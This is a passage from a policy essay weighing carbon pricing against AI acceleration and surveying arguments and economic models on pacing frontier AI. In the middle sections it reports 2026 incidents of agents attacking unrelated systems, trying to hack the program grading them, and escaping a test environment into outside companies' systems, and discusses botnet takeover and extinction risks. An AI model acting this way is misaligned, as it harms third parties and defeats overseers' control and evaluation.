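That difference matters because easier bargaining doesn't stop free riding. Suppose the factory has the right to pollute, and a filter costing $60,000 would be worth $10 to each of 10,000 residents. If everyone pays $6, everyone gains. But if enough others pay, a resident who refuses saves $6 and breathes the same cleaner air, so an agent that faithfully serves its owner will try to avoid paying. The residents could agree to go ahead only if everyone joins, but then any one of them could threaten to block the deal to get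 a larger share of the gains. A town can solve this by taxing everybody, but there is no world government that can tax countries.

To deal with residents who hold out for absurd sums, Krier suggests that neighbours pool their demands into one offer, and that people who keep naming extreme prices pay a tax on them. He also accepts that bargaining needs a state to enforce contracts, and that choosing who starts with which rights is a political decision. Countries have not settled who starts with which rights to emit, or how to enforce a deal. Poorer countries argue that those which industrialised early have already used more than their share of the atmosphere, and no court can compel a large country to pay for its emissions. Krier says only that agents might "perhaps one day" help with disputes between states.

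Many of the people climate change will harm can't bargain because they haven't been born. An AI agent could represent them, but it would have no money of theirs to offer, and it couldn't block anything unless today's voters gave it that power. The philosopher John Broome has suggested a partial solution, in which governments would borrow to compensate people who lose from cutting emissions, and later generations would repay the debt while living in a less damaged world. A finance ministry could do this now if voters allowed it.

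### Help for voters and negotiators

Some opposition to carbon prices may rest on misunderstanding, which AI could do more to address. Canada returned most of the money from its federal fuel charge to households, but many of them underestimated their rebates. The charge became so unpopular that the government ended it in April 2025. Worldwide revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% that year, largely because the Canadian charge ended, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. An AI program that showed each family how much it gained and lost might have helped, although opponents of the charge could also have used AI to make their case.

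In Krier's more ambitious idea, each citizen's agent would constantly take part in political deliberation and look for compromises with millions of others. He cites research in which AI systems inferred a person's or group's general principles from a few stated preferences. The research organisation Forethought expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold each other to them. A small country's delegation at climate talks can't afford dozens of lawyers and economists, but an AI adviser might help it work out what each proposal would cost.

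Finding a good deal is often easier than convincing people that it will be kept. In the coal example, the country could pay the company its full $1 billion and still leave everyone else better off. An AI system or a competent civil servant could calculate the payments, but the company also has to believe that future governments will keep making them. Krier acknowledges this difficulty, drawing on the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people in power can't reliably promise not to use that power differently later. He hopes that public records of every agreement would make it more embarrassing to break one. Canada's reversal suggests that publicity may not be enough, since the government openly abolished a well-known policy.

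### Whether growth would pay for protection

Growth might make a high carbon price more acceptable. In the model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, people give up a larger share of their income for safety as they get richer, and people could do the same for the climate. In the two-country example, each country would cut emissions on its own once it valued its share of the benefit at more than $6 billion, a rise of just over a fifth. But with ten countries, the value would have to rise more than sixfold.

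Growth adds to emissions. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes simulations by John Sterman and Jennifer Turliuk in which AI eventually makes the world economy 25% larger. Without stronger climate policy, expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. AI's own energy use accounts for only about 0.1°C of warming. Sterman and Turliuk conclude that warming could still stay below 2°C, but only with strong policies, including a meaningful carbon price.

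Their simulation doesn't test whether richer voters would demand such policies, so it can't rule out the hopeful view. Rich countries tend to charge more for carbon. The average price in Europe and Central Asia is $68 a tonne, more than three times the world average. But Canada is rich too, and the even richer United States has no national carbon price.

### The danger of counting on later technology

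Expecting a technology to solve climate change can weaken the policies a government would otherwise adopt, an effect researchers call mitigation deterrence. In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson trace such expectations through three decades of climate talks. In the early 1990s, governments hoped for more nuclear power and better energy efficiency. Next came equipment to capture carbon dioxide at power stations, and then plans to burn plants for energy and bury the carbon dioxide. Modellers included these technologies because they made targets look cheaper to reach, and policymakers used the models to justify gradual action. But companies built very little of the capture equipment, and some new fossil fuel plants went ahead on the promise that their owners could add it later.

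McLaren and Markusson call this pattern "prevarication" but say it need not be intentional. They don't discuss AI, but Eric Schmidt's preference for betting on AI over constraining its energy use seems to fit the pattern.

Waiting for AI before pricing carbon can lead to much higher total emissions, even if the technology eventually arrives. Suppose a carbon price would cut emissions by a billion tonnes a year starting now, and advanced AI would raise the possible cut to two billion in ten years' time. If governments waited for AI, they would take until year 20 to match the total cut from the price alone. If they introduced the price now and added AI when it arrived, they would have cut 30 billion tonnes by then instead of 20 billion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* makes the general point that policies which reduce emissions soon do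 far more good than later innovations. Advocates of faster AI rely on the fact that carbon dioxide accumulates, but this is also a reason not to wait for AI.

It is less clear how often deterrence happens. A history like McLaren and Markusson's can't show what governments would have done without the promised technologies. Markusson and colleagues admit that the debate has mostly been abstract, and the case studies they collected all come from Europe. In one of them, Danish climate policy gives a large role to biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil, and so lets intensive livestock farming continue. If less biochar is produced than planned, emissions will be higher than expected.

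Experiments with the public have found less cause for worry. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation*, tested about 340,000 people on Facebook. Messages about removing carbon dioxide or reflecting sunlight had little effect on their willingness to support an environmental charity, except when the messengers or framings were extreme. The worry is better founded for governments and industries, which can include an unproven technology in their plans and use it to postpone costly measures.

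### What cheap solar panels and batteries achieved

Advocates of technology can answer that it has worked where treaties failed. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990, despite three decades of negotiations. Over roughly the past fifteen years, the prices of solar panels and lithium-ion batteries have fallen by around 90%. People in countries with no carbon price now buy both to save money.

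In the two-country example, if cheaper technology lowers the cost of a cut from $6 billion to $4 billion, each country gains $1 billion by cutting even if the other does nothing. Neither has to trust the other, and no one has to enforce a treaty. Lack of knowledge is part of the obstacle here, because nobody yet knows how to make some clean products cheaply. Cheaper technology is therefore a better reason to want more capable AI than any of the hopes about bargaining.

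But governments did much to make solar panels cheap. Germany paid generous prices for solar power when it was still expensive, and China supported the factories that brought costs down. Bauer and Wagner note in *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition* that China now has a large lead in solar, wind and electric vehicles. Subsidies are easier to pass than taxes because the companies that receive them lobby to keep them. Prices also took decades of manufacturing to fall after the first practical solar cell in 1954, and AI could shorten that process only if factories and buyers kept up.

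Some emissions cuts will always cost extra. A cement works that captures its carbon dioxide has to buy and run more equipment, and its cement is no better for it. If AI reduced the cost of capture from $150 to $50 a tonne, a $50 carbon price would be enough to make capture worthwhile, and voters would accept that more readily than $150. Without a carbon price, the owner would still have no reason to buy the equipment.

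## The argument that moving fast is the greater danger

People who argue for moving fast point to what people lose while they wait for advanced AI. Their opponents answer that a delayed benefit still helps people, whereas nobody can undo an extinction caused by a superintelligence. If a cancer drug arrives in 2036 instead of 2035, everyone who falls ill after that can still take it.

The value of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 1 a year for a hundred years, but has a 10% chance of instead being deadly and causing a loss of 500. Using it now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40. Waiting a year and learning nothing is worth 39.1, because people lose a year of benefits and then take the same risk. But if a year of study would reveal for certain whether the technology is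 deadly, waiting is worth 89.1, because people would abandon it in the bad case. Even a study with only a 2% chance of detecting the danger, if it exists, would justify the delay.

So a delay can be worth a lot even if people learn very little from it. But if they learn nothing and make nothing safer, the delay is a pure loss, no matter how terrible the disaster they fear.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the benefits of superintelligence

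Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nobody to build superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. But in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they write that never creating minds smarter than our own would be a great tragedy. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to bring about AI as quickly as possible before he changed his mind. He and Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy, because humanity could take the time to do the job properly and have the benefits later.

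They accept that delaying a safe superintelligence would lead to deaths. But they expect a hurried one to kill everybody, including the sick and dying people it was supposed to save. They argue that those people would have a better chance with ordinary medical research, specialised AI tools that speed it up, and brain preservation. They add that nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

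The argument that even dying people would do better to wait holds only if disaster is very likely. Suppose a patient has two years to live and cares only about surviving. If a hurried superintelligence had a 95% chance of killing everyone, it would offer the patient at most a 5% chance of rescue, and experimental medicine might do better. If the chance of disaster were 20%, the alternatives might have to work up to 80% of the time to be the better choice. The case for waiting would then rest mainly on the interests of everyone else, who would run the same risk with less to gain.

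Those who expect disaster from superintelligence do so partly because they think people would have only one attempt at making it safe. Engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, but in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why building superintelligence means human extinction with Nate Soares*, Soares argues that superintelligence allows no retries. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the first system able to kill everyone has to be safe. Soares also argues that today's systems are hard to predict because developers "grow" them rather than craft them.

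Others oppose haste because they doubt that superintelligence is close. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the proposal, similar to Eric Schmidt's bet, that people should let climate change get worse for now to build a superintelligence that will solve it. The essay concludes that there isn't enough reason to think a system able to solve such problems is near. This objection is in tension with the one from Yudkowsky and Soares, because it gets weaker the nearer superintelligence is, while theirs gets more urgent. AI has advanced a great deal since the essay appeared.

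### Amodei's extra year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) asks for a much shorter delay. He says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes about the benefits of medical progress from experience. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He still wants companies to improve their models more slowly. He believes that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

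Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI systems do a growing share of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. The second is that in 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, repeatedly took unauthorised actions. In the case that worried him most, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, escaped from a test environment and got into the systems of three companies.

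Nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents are good evidence that current agents sometimes pursue a goal by means their makers would forbid, but weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Even such a botnet would fall well short of a global catastrophe, and the claim that worse would follow is a prediction.

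Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models can teach researchers a great deal. Here he concedes something to people who favor moving fast, because a pause then would have given up years of benefits for very little safety.

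He never estimates how many deaths his extra year or two would cause. He says only that progress would still seem fast and that companies could keep training models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes a law that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for that purpose. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days and to delay training its next model by at least six weeks.

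Critics who fear extinction found this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says the driver ought to stop because even slowing to 50 would not be enough, and he likens 14 days to slowing to 85. The comparison leaves out the reason for the journey. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital might reasonably creep forward, depending on how close the edge was likely to be.

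Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei asserts, more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei does usefully point out that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds in a throw of the dice.

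### AI risk as an unpriced externality

Developers may know the dangers and still not slow down by themselves. Economists explain this the same way they explain carbon emissions, which is that those who cause the harm don't bear all of it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI, that improves faster but might turn out to be harmful.

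Each sector of the economy decides when to switch to the new technology. The technology may prove to have harmful uses across many sectors, which is called a "disaster". If it does, some sectors can't switch back. A school system that depends on chatbots, for example, might be unable to remove them even after discovering that they harm learning. Each year without a disaster makes people somewhat more confident that none is coming.

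If the old technology produces 1 a year in a sector and the new one produces *Q*, society should want that sector to switch once

*Q* − 1 > μ × λ × η × *K*.

The left side is the year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then occur, η is the chance that the sector would be stuck, and *K* is the total future cost of being stuck. Gradual adoption is best because μ falls over time. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

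Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper gives an example in which a new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, the best path has no sector switching for about 18 years and takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If no disaster has happened by year 20, the probability of one has fallen only to about 8%, and just 3% of sectors should have switched. Adoption then speeds up, reaching close to 80% by year 40.

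A more powerful technology should take longer to spread. If it improves by 3.8% a year, the first sectors should adopt it after about nine years and the last after almost 60. This is because the damage it can do grows with its abilities, and because a few years' delay loses only a small part of its total value when most of that value lies in a rapidly growing future. Bostrom similarly argues that safety matters more than speed, but this argument doesn't depend on colonizing other galaxies.

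Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Suppose a disaster in one sector would cost society four times the sector's output, but the firm only twice its output. With the slower-growing technology above, the firm would switch after about 29 years, while society would want it to wait about 40. The damage the firm doesn't bear is an externality, so the argument for a price on carbon also supports a price on dangerous uses of AI.

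Firms can also adopt AI in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so the sector that society would want to switch last might switch first. Taxing AI at the same rate in every sector can't correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, if that is too complicated, a ban on AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

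The comparison with carbon has limits, however, because nobody can measure the risk from a new AI model the way a customs officer can weigh a shipload of coal. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a tax equal to the expected damage fails to produce the best result because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. Guerreiro and his co-authors would have the regulator choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system.

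Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that firms keep all the output the new technology produces, so firms in their model can err only by adopting it too quickly. Real firms can also adopt it too slowly. For example, a factory owner has little reason to install AI that cuts emissions if emitting is free. The externality argument therefore supports adopting AI cautiously where it endangers other people and quickly where it helps them.

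Reading the 40 years as advice would be a mistake, because Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the right parameter values. They also note that faster adoption might be best if regulation could prevent misuse. Their model assumes that the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it. The model is about how quickly to adopt AI, and it is little help in deciding whether to pause frontier development.

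### Learning by using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger by waiting, and they learn as much when no sector uses the technology as when every sector does. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the case for delay is sensitive to this assumption. If regulators instead learn about harms by observing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better, because harms are discovered sooner and regulators can react to them. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, draws the stronger conclusion that there is no longer any reason to delay.

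Suppose a chatbot makes one user in 10,000 seriously ill. In a trial with 1,000 people, researchers would probably see no cases, and running it for longer might not help. With a million users, they would see about a hundred cases, enough to notice the problem and withdraw the product. But a hundred people would be seriously ill, which is tolerable only because each case harms only one person.

Nobody could learn from the first serious failure if it killed everyone, so Gans's argument applies much better to chatbots in schools than to superintelligence. He doesn't recommend uncontrolled release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he proposes more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. But some dangers may appear only at a large scale, or only in a system clever enough to behave well during the experiment.

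The agent incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side. Researchers learned how the agents would behave by running them, as Gans would expect, and they could not have learned this by waiting longer with the models of 2023. But the agents broke into outside companies' systems, so those companies bore part of the harm.

### A speed limit on technology

People probably learn both by waiting and by doing, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, by deploying it more widely or developing it further, and can't reverse what it has done. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information, but scaling up risks locking in something dangerous and waiting postpones the gains.

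The firm in this model gains disproportionately if the technology turns out well or suffers too little if it turns out badly, so it tends to scale the technology further than society would want. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible guarantee against the worst case. This caps how far the firm may have scaled the technology by each date, and the cap changes as new information arrives. The firm pays nothing while it stays under the cap and may not exceed it.

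To set the cap, the regulator works out how quickly it would scale the technology if it ran the firm itself, using only what it knows. A firm that knows nothing more may scale up to the cap, which gives the regulator the path it would have chosen. A firm that stays below the cap may have learned something worrying, or may want to keep the option of stopping. Because the firm is biased towards speed, any caution that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for society, so staying below the cap can only improve on the regulator's own plan. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, with a finite number of technology levels, no other rule gives this guarantee without leaving the regulator a reason to change the rule later.

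None of this determines how low the cap should be. A regulator who expected to learn mostly from use might set a high one. The regulator must also be able to measure how far a firm has gone and stop it there, which would be hard with a laboratory in another country. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a simpler speed limit than the adaptive version, which would tighten after alarming test results and loosen after reassuring ones.

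### How much risk economic growth is worth

Even a well-designed limit leaves open how much danger is acceptable. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a planner should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In the 2023 working-paper version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a probability *h* of extinction. The planner should continue for another year as long as

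*h* × *v* < 10%,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If *h* is 1%, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption in expected lives and brings a gain of 10%, so the planner should start. If *h* is 2%, the cost is 12%, and the planner should never start at all.

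In the first case, the planner stops when *v* reaches 10. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer people put more value on staying alive. How fast *v* rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, *v* rises so slowly that the AI runs for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%.

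Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of only 2.5. At an extinction risk of 2% a year, that person would want to run the AI for a while, but the average American would want to shut it down immediately, so a single planner would have to override one of them.

Jones then considers a one-time risk of extinction, after which the survivors enjoy the benefits permanently. He also allows for the possibility that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and for a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. These are the highest risks worth taking:

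| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth, because there is a limit to how much good consumption can do anyone. An extra year of life, however, is the same kind of good that extinction takes away, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. Most of the economic case for accepting a large risk therefore comes from medicine, as it does in Bostrom's life-expectancy model, and very little from wealth.

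Caring more about the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. In the singularity case with γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the tolerable risk from 7% to 3% if AI brings only wealth, because the future being put at risk counts for more. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change in the discount rate raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

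That 91% should not persuade anyone to hurry, because Jones compares using AI with never using it and assumes that without AI the death rate stays at 1% a year forever. People could also build AI later, or lengthen lives by other means, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. Jones says it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, and to apply calculations like his only after that. Like Bostrom's simplest model, Jones's treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse would set lower limits.

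### Losses that delay makes permanent

Advocates of moving fast can object that the argument from irreversibility ignores the irreversible losses that delay causes. A cure that arrives a year late can't help those who have already died. Carbon dioxide that a better technology would have prevented stays in the air, and species driven extinct by warming do not return. The balance of power might also change permanently. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, presumably because he doubts that they could regain the lead.

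Brain preservation and carbon removal might make some of these losses reversible. But nobody has revived a preserved brain, and carbon removal is expensive, so neither is a good reason to dismiss the harm from delay.

The objection refutes the claim that delay merely postpones benefits, but it doesn't make the two kinds of loss equal in size. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of humanity. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them from its first day, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points would save more of the people now alive, on average. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for that delay. But longer delays need larger reductions in risk. On the same generous assumption, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by nearly eight points, which is impossible if the whole risk is 5%.

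## The argument for adopting today's AI while slowing the frontier

It would be much easier to weigh the deaths from delay against the deaths from haste if the AI that helps people were separate from the AI that endangers them. People who fear extinction from AI are not worried about wind forecasts, for example. If society can tell the two kinds of AI apart, it can speed up the first and slow down the second, and it doesn't have to choose a single pace for AI as a whole.

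Bostrom calls the general version of this idea differential technological development. In *Superintelligence*, he recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from dangers posed by nature or other technologies. He expects people to develop most possible technologies eventually if research continues, so a policy can change the order in which they arrive more easily than it can block one permanently.

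Suppose a cheap way to make dangerous viruses would arrive in 2032 and a reliable defence in 2035 (both dates are invented). If all of biology sped up by a year, both would arrive a year earlier, and people would still be defenceless for three years. Speeding up only the defence by three years, or delaying only the weapon by three years, would close the gap.

The idea also appeals to people who are unsure whether haste or delay is more dangerous. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that an extra year of alignment research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. On that estimate, haste would reduce total existential risk only if a year without superintelligence added more than one percentage point of risk from other causes. He calls his estimates very uncertain and recommends differential technological development either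 way.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a narrower version in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. His "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, favours technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software that is harder to hack. He prefers this to putting a world authority in charge of technology, because whoever ran the authority could abuse its power.

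Defences like these work best against people with limited skills and money, and a superintelligence could presumably find a way round them. Even a programme built around acceleration may therefore need a way to slow AI down. In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin suggested that, if milder rules failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

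### Tools and agents

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger of AI comes from combining intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts protein shapes is very good at a hard task but can do nothing else, and a self-driving car acts by itself but only on the road. Aguirre wants people to build many more such tools, but not systems that are strong in all three properties.

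His main proposal is to limit computing power to 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running it. An inspector can count operations more easily than judge what a system might do. But the limit is a rough measure of danger, since a better algorithm can produce a more capable system with the same number of operations.

The agents that attacked outside companies in 2026 were already general and fairly autonomous. Adopting today's AI is therefore a different policy from adopting only tools, and a government that followed Aguirre would hesitate to adopt some products already on sale.

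O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also prefer tools to agents, but they worry about harmless-looking tools too. They report that over 80% of studies describe AI's effects on the environment as positive, although most of those studies look at particular applications and neglect AI's effects on the economy as a whole. They expect rebound effects to outweigh any gains in efficiency, so they propose caps on resource use. A narrow program that finds oil poses no risk of taking over the world, but it can still make climate change worse.

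### What would still improve during a freeze

The simplest policy of this kind would stop AI at its present level and let everyone keep using it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI.

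A freeze on AI capabilities would still leave a lot of change to come. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, today's capabilities would, over 20 years, transform the world about as much as the internet did. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, the think tank CFG likewise expects widespread use of current AI to change the nature of work.

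The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives a less hopeful picture of one future with weaker AI. In that scenario, significant adoption brings only a "modest economic uplift", many workers lose their jobs, and security measures struggle to contain the harms. The economic boom comes only in a scenario where AI keeps improving and international standards keep most systems secure. These futures are imagined, so they prove nothing about growth rates, but they are a useful warning against assuming that a freeze would keep most of the benefits.

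### AI 2040: Plan A

Semafor describes the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal as a temporary pause in frontier research, and quotes Kokotajlo as saying "We’re not exactly de-growthers". The proposal isn't a freeze, but most of the growth he has in mind would come from systems that don't exist yet.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario built around a recommendation called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, a year before AI systems would otherwise have fully automated AI research. Companies have to publish how they train their models, which lets dozens of others catch up, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project recommends these policies and intends their effects in the scenario as predictions.

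Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. These models work on alignment and most of humanity's other problems inside secure data centres, where guards and monitoring systems keep them contained.

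Under this slowdown, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, while the rest live on a dividend from AI's output. A reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the rules meant to control this growth. AI-run industry may operate only in special economic zones, and production of robots and computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year. The United States is allowed 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one more costs about $200,000. The reviewer expects the limit on robots to slow growth considerably.

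An economy that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, so emissions per dollar of output would have to fall by 97% just to keep total emissions level. Plan A might still be good for the climate, because large numbers of robots could build solar farms faster than anyone has before, but growth alone wouldn't guarantee that. Governments in the scenario already license each robot, so they could easily make clean energy a condition of the licence.

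Alexander accepts part of the case for haste. He writes that the longer we delay AI, the more the danger from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats accumulates, until it equals the danger from AI, which falls with delay. He thinks this justifies waiting decades but not centuries. He presents the immediate choice as nanobots that eat the solar system in 2033 or cures for cancer in 2035, which makes delay look harmless. But if the fast path had an even chance of going well, it would have an even chance of saving some of the people who die of cancer in those two years, and their deaths would count against Plan A. An even chance of extinction would still mean far more expected deaths.

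Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose pausing AI development at the level of top experts, so they in effect concede that today's AI can't deliver everything people want. Their plan supports the claim that the frontier could move more slowly and still bring enormous benefits, but not the stronger claim that it could stop now with little loss of benefits.

### Governments that adopt too slowly

Slow adoption can also make the frontier more dangerous. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to existential dangers from AI. An agency whose staff check safety reports by hand will struggle if companies use AI to produce a hundred times as many. Vaintrob adds in Forethought's newsletter that democratic oversight has to keep up with the technological power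 of other groups.

She recommends preparing for two bad outcomes. In one, the government becomes largely ineffective. In the other, the government is cautious about adopting AI, so officials don't learn what these systems get wrong, and a few years later a crisis frightens it into installing advanced AI in a hurry.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that federal adoption has accelerated in recent years, although a handful of large agencies account for most of the use. An agency outside that group may still be as unprepared as Vaintrob feared.

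A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the EA Forum objected that faster adoption would make the government more dependent on AI systems. This could undermine the purpose of adopting them faster, because officials who rely on a company's model every day will be reluctant to shut it down. Buying from several suppliers, or running models on government computers, would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

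Vaintrob's argument is not a reason to train stronger models sooner. The gap between AI companies and governments depends on how fast the companies advance as well as how slowly governments adopt AI, so slowing the frontier would also narrow it.

### Forecasting for the grid

Whether the useful systems are separate from the dangerous ones depends on the task. A specialised system is enough for grid forecasting. The Chilean model that reduced curtailment predicts only a few quantities from weather and electricity data. A general-purpose model from 2026 can help engineers write the software and clean up old records, which is useful at a utility with few programmers.

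Forecasting for the power grid fits the argument for tools almost perfectly, because stronger AI would add little. Forecasts are already good enough to be worth using almost everywhere, and even a perfect forecast can't make up for missing transmission lines. Giving a general agent control of the grid would also create a new danger for a small gain.

### Discovering materials

The argument fits materials discovery less well. Specialised models such as GNoME can already generate more candidates than chemists can test. General models can read the research literature, propose experiments and write the code that runs laboratory equipment, so they help with the slower work after screening. Thousands of copies of a system as good as the best chemists, working day and night, would presumably help much more.

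Even so, the delay from a pause would be shorter than the pause itself, because chemists would keep working. With instant screening, the battery still needs thirteen more years of testing and development. Suppose stronger AI could cut this to eight. If that AI arrived three years late, chemists would already have done three of the thirteen years' work, and with its help they would finish the remaining ten years' work in a little over six. The battery would arrive after about nine years and two months instead of eight years, a delay of 14 months. If only a superintelligence could find the battery at all, the delay would be the full three years.

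A model that predicts how molecules behave can help somebody design a poison as well as a catalyst, and the danger is greater in biology. Kokotajlo thinks the world can mostly manage misuse by small groups, except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. A specialised system can still be dangerous. Differential development would mean giving battery researchers a model with little capability in virology, even if one model for everything were cheaper.

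### Reaching an international agreement

Specialised AI systems can already monitor much of what countries would promise in a climate agreement, and general AI models can help a small delegation understand a draft treaty. Neither stops countries from free riding. A superintelligence might not stop them either, unless it forced them to comply, which people who want an agreement presumably don't want.

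In Plan A's scenario, human governments strike an extraordinarily demanding bargain in 2029 to keep superintelligence from arriving. If they could do that, they could also agree on a carbon price without superintelligence, which is awkward for anyone who says that only advanced AI can bring about such an agreement.

A bargain on AI has some advantages over one on emissions. Only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, and Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Nearly every household and business, by contrast, burns fuel. Leaders may also fear an AI disaster during their own time in office, whereas much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on their successors. These differences come from incentives and the number of polluters, which a more intelligent adviser wouldn't change.

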